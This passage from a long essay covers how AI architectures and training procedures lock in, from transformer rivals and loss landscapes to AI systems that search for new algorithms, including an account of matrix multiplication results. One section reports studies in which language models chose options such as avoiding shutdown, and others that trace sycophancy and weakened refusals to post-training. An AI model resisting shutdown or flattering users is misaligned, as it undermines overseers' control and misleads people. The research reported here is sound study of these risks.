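Mobius, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, departs further from the transformer. In a transformer, each layer has its own feed-forward network, where researchers think the model stores much of its knowledge. Mobius puts all of that knowledge in one large shared store, which its attention layers can read from repeatedly. A late layer can therefore use knowledge that a transformer would have kept in an early one.

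*Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) compares a Mobius model with a transformer, each with 7 billion weights and trained from scratch. Mobius needed only 62.6% as much text to reach the transformer's final score on general knowledge. Training a 35-billion-weight model from scratch cost too much, so Mobius's designers converted Qwen3.5, a finished model from Alibaba, and trained it further. The converted model averaged 67.9 on general tests, against 65.1 for Qwen3.5, and answered nearly four times as fast. This comparison is much weaker than the first because the converted model had also received another trillion tokens of training.

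Mobius may be better than the transformer, or its advantage may disappear at scale, as that of MiniMax's first hybrid did. Researchers could find out only with a full-size run, the same problem that Cowan's reactor planner faced.

Even affordable tests can mislead. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) trained each of two architectures with different optimisers. After 5 billion tokens, a different optimiser seemed best for each architecture, by about 0.02 nats, a unit of prediction error. After 30 billion tokens, the choice of optimiser made almost no difference to either. Sun adds that repeating last month's experiment on this month's data can reverse the result. A developer with a well-tuned transformer has already worked through such problems once, and would have to do so again for a rival architecture.

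Prefix caching, one of the most valuable tools for running a finished model, lets a server save its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. This is easy with ordinary attention because the server stores separate keys and values for each token and can reuse as many as match. A linear attention layer combines all the earlier tokens into a single memory, so the server needs a copy of that memory saved close to the point where the two prompts diverge.

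Moonshot charges $3.00 per million tokens of new input to K3 and $0.30 per million for cached input. In programming work, more than 90% of the input is cached, so the average price is about $0.57. Without caching, customers would pay roughly five times as much for input, which could wipe out the saving from a cheaper architecture.

Moonshot wrote the missing software itself and gave it to vLLM, a free program that many companies use to run models. Shortly before the weights came out, engineers from Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD were finishing the work needed to run K3 on the first day (vLLM, 2026). So the tools are an obstacle, but a determined company can overcome it. This is probably becoming easier, since towards the end of K3's development an early version of the model was doing most of the team's work on speeding up its chip code.

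### Is the field narrowing?

A researcher can be free to try a new architecture but unable to get funding for it. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, analysed a large collection of AI papers and found that the range of topics had stopped widening. Company research covered fewer topics than university research, had more influence, and leaned towards methods that need a lot of data and computation. The study ended before ChatGPT, and funding has become much more concentrated since. In the first half of 2025, 11 companies received more than a third of American venture capital, about $70 billion. At least one of the transformer's creators is unhappy with the result. *'Attention is all you need' coauthor says he's 'sick' of transformers* reports remarks that Llion Jones of Sakana AI made at a conference in October 2025.

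The usual reply is that useful new methods spread fast. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek published its own version in January 2025, and the other leading developers followed within months. On this view, a better architecture would spread the same way, because the companies with the biggest data centres would copy it and train it at a scale its inventor couldn't afford.

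But developers add reasoning training to models that already exist. They don't have to give up the old weights or rewrite the software, so its quick spread shows less about architecture than people sometimes suggest. New attention layers are a better test, and they have spread quickly too. Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention in October 2025, and within eleven months it was in models from at least three other developers. Mistral, Tencent and Moonshot now use versions of the sparse attention that DeepSeek introduced in 2025.

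I would expect none of this if the transformer were locked in the way QWERTY is.

Developers replace parts as soon as they see a gain, and no customer has to relearn anything. The evidence fits merit better than lock-in as the reason the transformer has lasted, but it has one large gap. Designs that differ from the transformer throughout, like pure Mamba-3 or Mobius, have won small-scale comparisons but have never been tested at full size. If one of them is better, the cost of finding out is keeping developers away from it. That would be second-degree path dependence, since nobody yet knows that it is better.

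The third possibility, that there is little better to find, remains open. Sparse, linear and full attention reach similar scores, but the models that use them otherwise share most of their parts.

### The argument over a new paradigm

Some of the best-known people in the field expect a new architecture. Dubach quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, telling students "I bet there is another new architecture to find" that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM.

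Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta around the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs. He argues that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, and wants systems that learn to predict, in abstract form, how the world changes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people do.

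Both men object mostly to what models learn and how they learn it. LeCun's former group at Meta built several of its world-predicting systems out of transformers, so the field could follow this advice and keep the architecture. Language models have also improved greatly since the two made these arguments, so it is hard to argue that the existing approach had reached its limits by 2025.

Moonshot is among the defenders of scaling. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company thinks open-weight developers have invested too little in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Most of their models have stayed at around a trillion weights, and Moonshot expects them to fall further behind closed models unless that changes. Sun, at MiniMax, also writes that "scaling remains the name of the game". Neither company treats scale as a substitute for better design. A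 more efficient architecture makes a large data centre worth more. K3 was both the largest open-weight model of its time and one of the least like the 2017 transformer.

All the evidence so far comes from models with published designs, and the strongest models are not among them. Moonshot itself says K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not published the size of its models since GPT-4 and that Anthropic has not published the architecture of the models it sells. Many people in the industry believe the closed models follow the same broad design as the open ones. They may well be right, but a company that had found a better design would have good reason to keep it secret.

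### The Rush–Frankle wager

The computer scientists Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle wins if one does.

Forecasters have favoured Frankle, though by very different margins. Metaculus, a forecasting site, opened a question on the same outcome in 2024, and in October 2025 its users put the chance at 98%. In April 2026 the probability was 64% on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money betting market. One trader there had stopped betting on Rush after deciding that researchers would mostly work on reinforcement learning instead of looking for new architectures.

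With less than a month left in the bet, no published rival has displaced the transformer, so Frankle will almost certainly win on any ordinary reading of "transformer-like". A strict judge could still refuse to call Kimi K3.1 Pro a transformer, because three quarters of its layers use linear attention, a kind of recurrence. The models with the best results are even harder to judge, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to disclose their architectures.

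## Training runs: designed procedures, minds found by local search

People designed the architecture of every model in the last two cases, but gradient descent set the weights, which hold the models' knowledge and habits. So premise 3, that designers don't share evolution's limits, is at best half true of such minds. Engineers can choose any architecture and training procedure they can think of, but the procedure finds the weights by small steps from wherever it starts.

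### Two valleys

Training lowers a network's error, so this landscape is a fitness landscape turned upside down, with the best designs at the bottom of valleys. Take a network with a single weight, x, whose error is

f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x

The curve has two valleys. One has its bottom near x = 0.96, where the error is 0.29, and the other near x = −1.04, where it is −0.31. (Real errors are rarely negative, but only the difference matters here.) Between them is a hump 1.01 high. Gradient descent measures the slope at the current point and steps downhill:

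new x = x − (step size) × (4x³ − 4x + 0.3)

Start at x = 2 with a step size of 0.01:

1. The slope is 24.3, so x falls by 0.243 to 1.757.
2. The slope is now 15.0, so x falls to 1.607.
3. The slope and the steps keep shrinking, and x settles near 0.96, where the slope is zero.

The other valley is lower, but every small step towards it from 0.96 raises the error. A search that started at −2 would have found it. So would a search that started at 2 with a step size of 0.1, because its first step goes to −0.43, past the hump. The larger step used no extra information about the lower valley and only happened to cross the hump.

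### Why a billion weights are different

A search over one weight is stuck if the error rises to the left and to the right, but a search over a billion weights is stuck only if the error rises in every direction. Suppose that, at a point where the slope is zero, each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. With ten weights, the chance that all of them curve up is one in 1,024, and with a hundred it is about one in 10³⁰. The directions in a real network aren't independent, but the chance still falls as the number of weights grows.

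Nearly all the other level points are saddles, like a mountain pass, which is the lowest point on the ridge and the highest point on the road across it. A search can leave a saddle by moving downhill, as the road does. Genes with hundreds of letters can escape most local peaks for much the same reason.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, drew this argument from the physics of random surfaces. On these surfaces, level points with a high error are almost always saddles, and the valley bottoms are nearly as low as the lowest one. They trained a small network on shrunken pictures and located the level points on its error surface. As the theory predicted, points with higher error had more directions leading down from them. Saddles still cause trouble because the ground around them is so flat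 that a search can seem to have stopped.

Theorists later corrected the stronger claim that large networks have no bad valleys at all. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) constructs some for networks of any depth and width. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) reports that a deliberate search easily found some where a deep network does no better than a simple linear one. But ordinary training rarely ends in one, or it wouldn't work as well as it does.

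Larger networks seem less likely to get stuck during training. The review *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) cites evidence that small two-layer networks often get stuck, and that the loss landscape becomes simpler as networks grow. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes proofs that wide networks have no "bad basin", which is roughly a walled-off valley whose floor is higher than the lowest point elsewhere in the landscape.

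The one-weight curve therefore exaggerates the danger of getting stuck, and large networks probably seldom get badly stuck on their training task. But two networks with the same training error can still perform differently on new examples or respond differently to the next round of training.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

Natural selection is also a local search, but it works with much less information.

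| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to the next step | Which existing variants leave more offspring | The slope of the error for every weight |
| What changes | The mix of genes in a population | All the weights of one network |
| Intermediate designs | Must survive and reproduce | Can be useless |
| Basic plan | Can change too | Stays fixed |

A small random change to a billion weights has about an even chance of lowering the error, but nearly all of the movement is in directions that make little difference. Typically only about one part in 32,000, the square root of a billion, is along the direction that reduces the error fastest. Backpropagation calculates that direction for all the weights at once, using about three times the arithmetic of running the network.

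A population does better than a single random nudge because it tries many variants in parallel. The variants with more offspring shift the average, so the average goes uphill although no animal has measured a slope. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) traces this idea back to Fisher and cites a formula by the biologist Steven Frank that covers both processes:

change = M × f + b + ξ

Here f is the force, such as the slope, M sets how strongly each trait or weight responds to it, b is a bias and ξ is random noise. In evolution, M is the heritable variation in the population. If all the animals have the same genes for leg length, selection for longer legs has no effect until a mutation arises. Gradient descent, by contrast, can change any weight at any time.

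One kind of artificial evolution makes very small random changes to a network's weights, keeping every improvement and some of the changes that make the network worse. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows that, averaged over the noise, this process follows a form of gradient descent.

Training and natural selection are similar kinds of search, but training is much faster. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained networks in stretches of 5 billion tokens, adjusting every weight 9,537 times per stretch. In 9,537 generations, natural selection could spread only about a dozen genes with a 3% advantage, one after another, through a population of 100,000.

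Engineers can also reshape the loss landscape by choosing different training data, or abandon a run and start again from a different point. Both are global design choices made from outside the search.

### Early lessons that last

If surgeons remove a baby's cataract too late, the child may never see well with that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found a similar effect in a network trained to recognise objects in images 32 pixels wide. They blurred the images for the first part of training by shrinking them to 8 pixels wide and enlarging them again. They then gave the network 160 passes through the clear images, as many as a network trained without blurring got.

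When the images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was much higher, up to three times the normal level. Forty passes of blur did the most harm early on, when the network was learning rapidly, and little or none later. Turning the images upside down did no lasting damage. Replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them, apparently because the network learns nothing about images from noise but learns from blurred images to expect no fine detail.

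These networks were small, but the effect isn't limited to one architecture. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that critical periods also occur in networks that only multiply and add, and that the periods there depend mainly on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

An old network can be a bad starting point even if there was nothing wrong with its early data. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained some networks on half of an image collection and then on all of it. Others started from random weights and trained on the whole collection. These were their scores on unseen images:

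| Network and optimiser | Fresh start | Continued from the first half |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, plain gradient descent | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The continued networks fitted their training images about as well as the fresh ones, so they weren't stuck at a high training error. The starting point made no significant difference in logistic regression, a simple statistical method whose error has only one minimum. Ash and Adams could close the gap by changing the settings, but training then took as long as starting from scratch, because the networks seemed to lose what they had learned.

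Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", is a partial restart that multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise. With a factor of 0.6, a weight of 0.5 becomes roughly 0.3. In several of their tests this closed the gap, and training was still faster than from a fresh start.

### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. In each task, a network had to learn to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as cats and houses, from 250 passes through 1,200 images. The tasks didn't get harder. The networks classified up to 88% of images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did barely better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

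In a second test, an 18-layer network learned 100 kinds of object, five more at a time, while still practising the old ones. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. In another test, a simulated ant-like robot's walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot failed every attempt, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

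Inside these networks, many units had gone almost permanently silent. Dohare and colleagues tried several remedies. L2 regularisation, which pulls all the weights towards zero during training, often helped, and so did shrink and perturb. Some popular techniques, including Adam, made the problem worse. Their own method, continual backpropagation, worked best:

1. Keep a running score of how much each unit contributes to the network's output.
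2. Every so often, give the least useful unit new random incoming weights. In a layer of 512 units this happened about once every 200 updates.
3. Set the new unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that it doesn't disturb what the network already knows.
4. Protect it from replacement until it has had time to learn something.

With this method, the object-recognition network no longer fell behind one retrained from scratch. Dohare and colleagues point out that the method combines gradient descent with variation and selection, so it looks rather like evolution. The experiments also give some support to Hanson's idea that minds stiffen with use, as old software does, because the networks stiffened even though they had no bodies to age. But they stiffened only under standard training, and replacing a few units at a time prevented it.

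It is less clear how much this matters for language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, and from time to time tested how efficiently a copy learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at it, though the effect was small and the larger models held out longer. They fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

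tokens before decline = 5 billion × 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. Doubling a model's size postpones the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion about 9 trillion, though both figures go well beyond the sizes tested. Three of the smaller models also declined when the languages were mixed together, as they are in ordinary training.

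Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, had already seen a related problem in a real model with a billion weights. They compared a version trained on 3 trillion tokens with an earlier one trained on 2.3 trillion. The later version was better at first, but scored up to 3% worse after both had the same extra training in following instructions. A 7-billion-weight model showed no such drop at up to 3 trillion tokens.

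Their explanation suggests that the model had become more brittle than rigid, because the same size of change to its weights destroyed more of what it had learned. Either way, the version with the lowest error may not be the best one to build on. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that pulling the weights towards zero more strongly during the first stage of training made models more adaptable. Some models that looked worse at the end of that stage did better after the next.

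### Do early dispositions survive?

After pretraining, developers turn a language model into an assistant through post-training, which uses smaller sets of examples and feedback. They want to know whether post-training can overwrite attitudes the model picked up earlier.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion weights that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. They then gave the models situations with two options, one of them the kind of act that safety researchers worry about, such as avoiding shutdown.

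| Training text | Chose the bad option before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Extra accounts of AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Extra accounts of AI behaving well | 9% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary model, so the effect of the bad examples didn't simply persist. The extra accounts made up only about 1% of the training text. Tice and colleagues trained each model once and didn't test the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

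A smaller experiment shows path dependence more cleanly. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made copies of a partly trained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the amount the model had already received. After identical instruction training, a copy that had finished on ordinary web text and one that had finished on safety text scored within about a point of each other. Both then received the same further training on which of two answers is better. The web copy's rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0.

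Two models that looked the same on the usual tests responded differently to the same training because their earlier training had differed. The safety text had to come last to have this effect, and the effect almost disappeared when that text was a tiny fraction of the total. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so a developer would probably need much more than 500 million tokens of safety text.

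Other research is mixed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later. Abilities also seem to come mostly from pretraining. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training greatly reduces the extra information needed to get good performance from a model. *EvoLM* (2025) cites similar evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies patterns the model already has.

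Sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's stated opinion, seems to depend less on early training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares which questions 29 models gave in on before and after post-training. On a scale where the finished model's pattern scores 1, the pretrained models had a median of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.31, so nearly all of that pattern formed in post-training. How much early training constrains a model probably depends on the trait, and nobody has run such controlled comparisons on the largest models.

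### How fresh is a fresh start?

A developer can delete a model's weights and start again from random numbers, whereas a species can't start over with new genes. Training each of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. The leading models need vastly more, which is a good reason to reuse old weights.

New models can inherit from old ones in other ways too. In distillation, a new model learns to reproduce an older one's outputs. Developers can also add text written by earlier models to the training data.

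Since August 2026 the European Union has enforced a rule that developers publish a summary of what they trained each general-purpose model on. The summaries also mention any earlier model it was built from. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior one. But Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists seven later models based on Gemini 3 Pro, from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

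Models built on earlier ones have still improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model scored 77.1% on a test of abstract puzzles, up from 31.1% for the model it was built on, released three months earlier.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) likewise says that the model isn't a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, and the company's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 say the same of those models. All three summaries also cover "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which suggests that OpenAI, like Google, builds several releases on one base. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists only "Not applicable" under model dependencies, which probably means that Opus 5 isn't a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model either.

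Leading developers therefore seem to start again with a new base model every so often and build on it in between. A flaw in a base model could carry over to every model built on it, but only until the next restart. A company that pays for a restart also gets the benefit, as with the switch to the transformer.

A model that starts from random weights can still inherit from earlier models through text. Google says that it used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data, and that it trains on users' chats with Gemini. Anthropic says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 included text generated by other models. Such text can affect a new model's dispositions. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, six earlier models wrote the nearly 15 million documents about good and bad AI behaviour that changed how models with entirely new weights behaved. Developers have a choice that no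 species has, because they can read what the old models wrote and leave out what they don't want to pass on.

It is hard to tell from outside how much they pass on. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin found 80 of the European summaries and identified another 46 models that should have had one. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* mostly gives the summaries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a C or C+ for transparency. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* adds that Anthropic doesn't list the models that generated its synthetic data.

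## AI systems that search for new algorithms and AI designs

In ordinary training, a machine finds the weights but people choose the architecture. Researchers have spent the past decade trying to automate that choice too. Machine search could free designers from some of the lock-in seen in the earlier cases if it finds very different designs that people miss. If it mostly makes small changes faster than people do, designers will reach the same local optima sooner.

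### Searching inside limits that people set

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to design others:

1. The designer network describes an image-recognition network layer by layer, choosing settings such as the size of each filter from short lists.
2. The system trains that network on small pictures and measures its accuracy on pictures it hasn't seen.
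3. The accuracy serves as a reward, which makes the designer network more likely to produce similar designs if the score was good.

The system trained 12,800 designs on 800 GPUs. The best one misclassified 3.65% of test images, compared with 3.74% for the best similar network designed by people. But people had chosen the task, the building blocks and the settings the system could try. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that picking designs at random from such a set of options could compete with the leading search methods, which suggests that much of the skill had gone into choosing the options.

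*Primer* (So et al., 2021) describes a search that started from the transformer, could alter individual operations, and tested the results as small language models. Most of the gain came from two changes, one of which was to square the output of a simple function in the feed-forward network. Nvidia adopted that change in its Nemotron-4 models, so architecture search has contributed to a large language model, though the change was small.

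*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave the machine much more freedom. It began with empty programs and about 65 basic mathematical operations. People fixed the operations, the test tasks and the division of each program into three parts, which set up the memory, make predictions and learn from errors. The system then repeatedly copied one of the better programs, changed the copy at random, tested it and deleted the oldest program. The tasks were tiny, such as telling two kinds of object apart in heavily compressed pictures, so each processor core could test thousands of programs a second.

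From this start, evolution reinvented gradient descent and small neural networks, then refinements such as adding noise to the inputs. The best program classified about 84% of test pictures correctly, compared with 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network. That is impressive for blind search, but researchers already knew nearly everything it found, and the evolved programs were not used in leading models. The programs were also only a few dozen instructions long, about the limit Yudkowsky described for genetic algorithms in 2007.

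### Language models that write the mutations

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps the evolutionary cycle but has a language model write the changes:

1. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write a test that gives every version a score.
2. The system shows the language model some of the best versions so far, with their scores.
3. The model proposes an edit, and the system tests the new version.
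4. Good versions join the collection, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve's language model was trained on a great deal of code, so its edits are much more likely to help than random ones. The system can improve programs hundreds of lines long within a few thousand proposals. Yudkowsky's limit has therefore held up fairly well for random mutation, but not for evolution with an informed source of mutations.

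Google uses some of AlphaEvolve's results. Dubach reports that AlphaEvolve sped up one of the small programs that run Gemini on Google's chips by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This did not change Gemini's architecture.

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that applied a similar cycle to architecture itself. Language models proposed a design, wrote the code, trained the model and analysed the result. People chose DeltaNet as the starting point and gave the system a library of about 100 papers. The system ran 1,773 experiments, first with models of about 20 million weights, and tested the more promising designs at 340 million. The paper reports 106 designs that beat the human-designed ones the system started from, though the best led rivals such as Mamba-2 by only about a point on average. The large hybrid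 models published in 2026 use layers that people designed, such as Kimi Delta Attention.

AutoResearch, a 630-line script that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, lets an agent edit training code and run five-minute experiments. Dubach reports that the agent found about 20 improvements to code Karpathy had already tuned closely, and that they carried over to larger models. The agent made these tweaks very quickly, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%.

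### Fifty years of matrix multiplication

The best evidence of a leap comes from mathematics. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and for centuries people thought this was the fastest possible. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications, but instead found a way to do it with seven.

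Saving one multiplication matters because the trick also works on blocks. A large matrix divides into four blocks, each of those into four smaller ones, and so on. Every time n doubles, the work grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8, so it grows as n^2.807. In general, a scheme that multiplies v-by-v matrices with r multiplications gives

exponent = log r / log v

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve searched for matrix multiplication schemes at 54 small sizes. It matched the best known result in 38 and improved on it in 14. Its most famous scheme multiplies four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. That gives an exponent of 2.792, which the number of additions doesn't affect, but people had reached much lower exponents for very large matrices decades earlier.

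| Date | Best exponent | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | Rows times columns |
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen's seven multiplications |
| 1990 | 2.375477 | Laser method |
| 2023 | 2.371866 | Laser method |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | Laser method |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Laser method |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Laser method, with AlphaEvolve |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI's model |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's model |

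The laser method, which Strassen also invented, starts with a scheme that computes many overlapping matrix products at once. It combines many copies of the scheme and deletes entries until the remaining products are independent. After 1990, researchers mostly looked for better ways to choose what to delete. François Le Gall, who worked on the problem, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the gains since 1987 had been "small and … extremely difficult to obtain".

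They also knew that the method was limited, because Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had proved in 2015 that a wide class of its variants, all starting from the same scheme, could never reach an exponent below 2.3078. But they didn't know where to find a better method.

In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026), Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities lowered the exponent slightly further. They reformulated the problem of what to delete so that they could use gradient descent on 7 million adjustable numbers instead of about 25,000. This lowered the exponent by 0.000097, and AlphaEvolve's improvements to their search program lowered it by another 0.000065. The researchers had told AlphaEvolve to work within the laser method, so it could only improve that method rather than look for a different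 one.

### Starting from polynomials

OpenAI's model reached 2.258 in late September and 9/4, or 2.25, in a manuscript the company published on 6 October. The drop from 2.371177 to 2.25 is about 28 times the total progress between 1990 and August 2026.

Its method starts from polynomials, which are unusually cheap to multiply. The obvious way to multiply 2 + 3x by 4 + 5x takes four multiplications, but three are enough:

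1. Put x = 0, 1 and −1 into both polynomials. The first gives 2, 5 and −1, and the second gives 4, 9 and −1.
2. Multiply the matching values to get 8, 45 and 1.
3. Only one polynomial of this degree takes those three values, and it is 8 + 22x + 15x².

Multiplying two polynomials with 100 terms each takes 199 multiplications this way instead of 10,000. The hard part is turning this saving into one for matrices. OpenAI's proof showed that a fast method must exist but didn't construct one. Within a month, explicit algorithms appeared in Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) and Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026).

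Pass's version shows where the saving comes from. Suppose we have to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on.

1. Multiply A by the differences P₁ − xP₂, P₂ − xP₃ and so on. There are only c of these.
2. Shift the results and add them up. The middle terms cancel, which leaves A × P₁ at the low powers of x and minus A × (the last P) at the high powers.
3. Read off A × P₁, and use it to recover the other products one at a time.
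4. If c is large enough, there is an unused stretch between the two ends of the sum. Fit part of one more product into it.

So c multiplications give c + 2 results, though the last is only partial, and each encoded polynomial is just one term longer than the original. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and applies it to all three dimensions of a matrix product. The exponent can then come as close as anyone likes to

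(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This is 2.367 when c = 10, which is lower than anything the laser method achieved, and 2.261 when c = 100. It approaches 9/4 as c grows.

### How big a leap it was

The new method is very different from the older laser method. When several products share an input, the laser method has to delete all but one, whereas the new method separates them and keeps them all, with a fixed fivefold overhead. This comparison comes from *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), which surveys 38 groups of OpenAI's manuscripts and grades the central idea in each. Xie considers this idea new as a way to bound the matrix multiplication exponent, though the grades are provisional and relied on AI readings.

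The parts are mostly old, as they were in the successful leaps in the programming contests. The interpolation trick, the theory that OpenAI's proof relies on (published by Strassen in 1988) and the Fourier transform it uses were all standard tools. Xie also found that the general plan resembles the one in a 2026 paper by Alman and Li, which the manuscript didn't cite.

In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) work through the simplest version of the idea by hand and get an exponent of 2.74, and a slightly different start gives 2.695. Both are far worse than 2.371, so someone who had tried the idea on small cases could easily have dropped it before getting further. But Amanov and colleagues also get 2.3212 from an old scheme of Strassen's, so people who had the right theory were closer to the better result than they knew.

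The comparison with AlphaEvolve suggests that what people fix in advance matters a lot. DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a method to improve, while OpenAI gave its model open research questions and let it choose its own approach. The models also differed in ability, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from that freedom.

### A hard ceiling at 9/4

On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication cannot be lower than 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that any algorithm for multiplying n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. Earlier lower bounds were only fixed multiples of n², such as 2.5n², so an exponent of 2 was still possible.

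If a faster method existed, it could be used repeatedly to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and repeated shrinking would take them below it. OpenAI has also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, since the product has only n² entries to write down. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in this answer. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says he doubted them without a strong argument, and had expected any proof of a limit above 2 to be about as hard as settling whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions.

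So the field had been stuck, and it was also not far from a hard limit on speed. Between 1969 and August 2026, people had covered about 84% of the distance from 3 to 2.25. The tiny gains near 2.371 would have looked much the same whether the limit was 2.371 or 2, so it took a better method to show that the field was stuck and a proof to locate the limit. Amanov and colleagues had already shown in October that the new ingredients could not get below 2.25, but this left open whether some other method could.

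This was second-degree path dependence at most, in the terms used for keyboards and reactors, because nobody knew of the better method. Switching to it also took very little effort, since there were no users to retrain. Other mathematicians were building on the new approach within weeks.

None of this makes today's chips faster. The exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices and leaves out constant factors. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

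### The case that AI agents weaken lock-in

AI agents make it much easier to try ideas far from existing approaches. *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 research questions. By late November the collection held 730 manuscripts in 375 groups, and each selected result had taken on average about three hours of the computation ChatGPT Pro uses for thinking. Few mathematicians would spend two years on an idea that is unlikely to work, but it is easy to risk three hours of a machine's time, and the machine can pursue thousands of questions at once.

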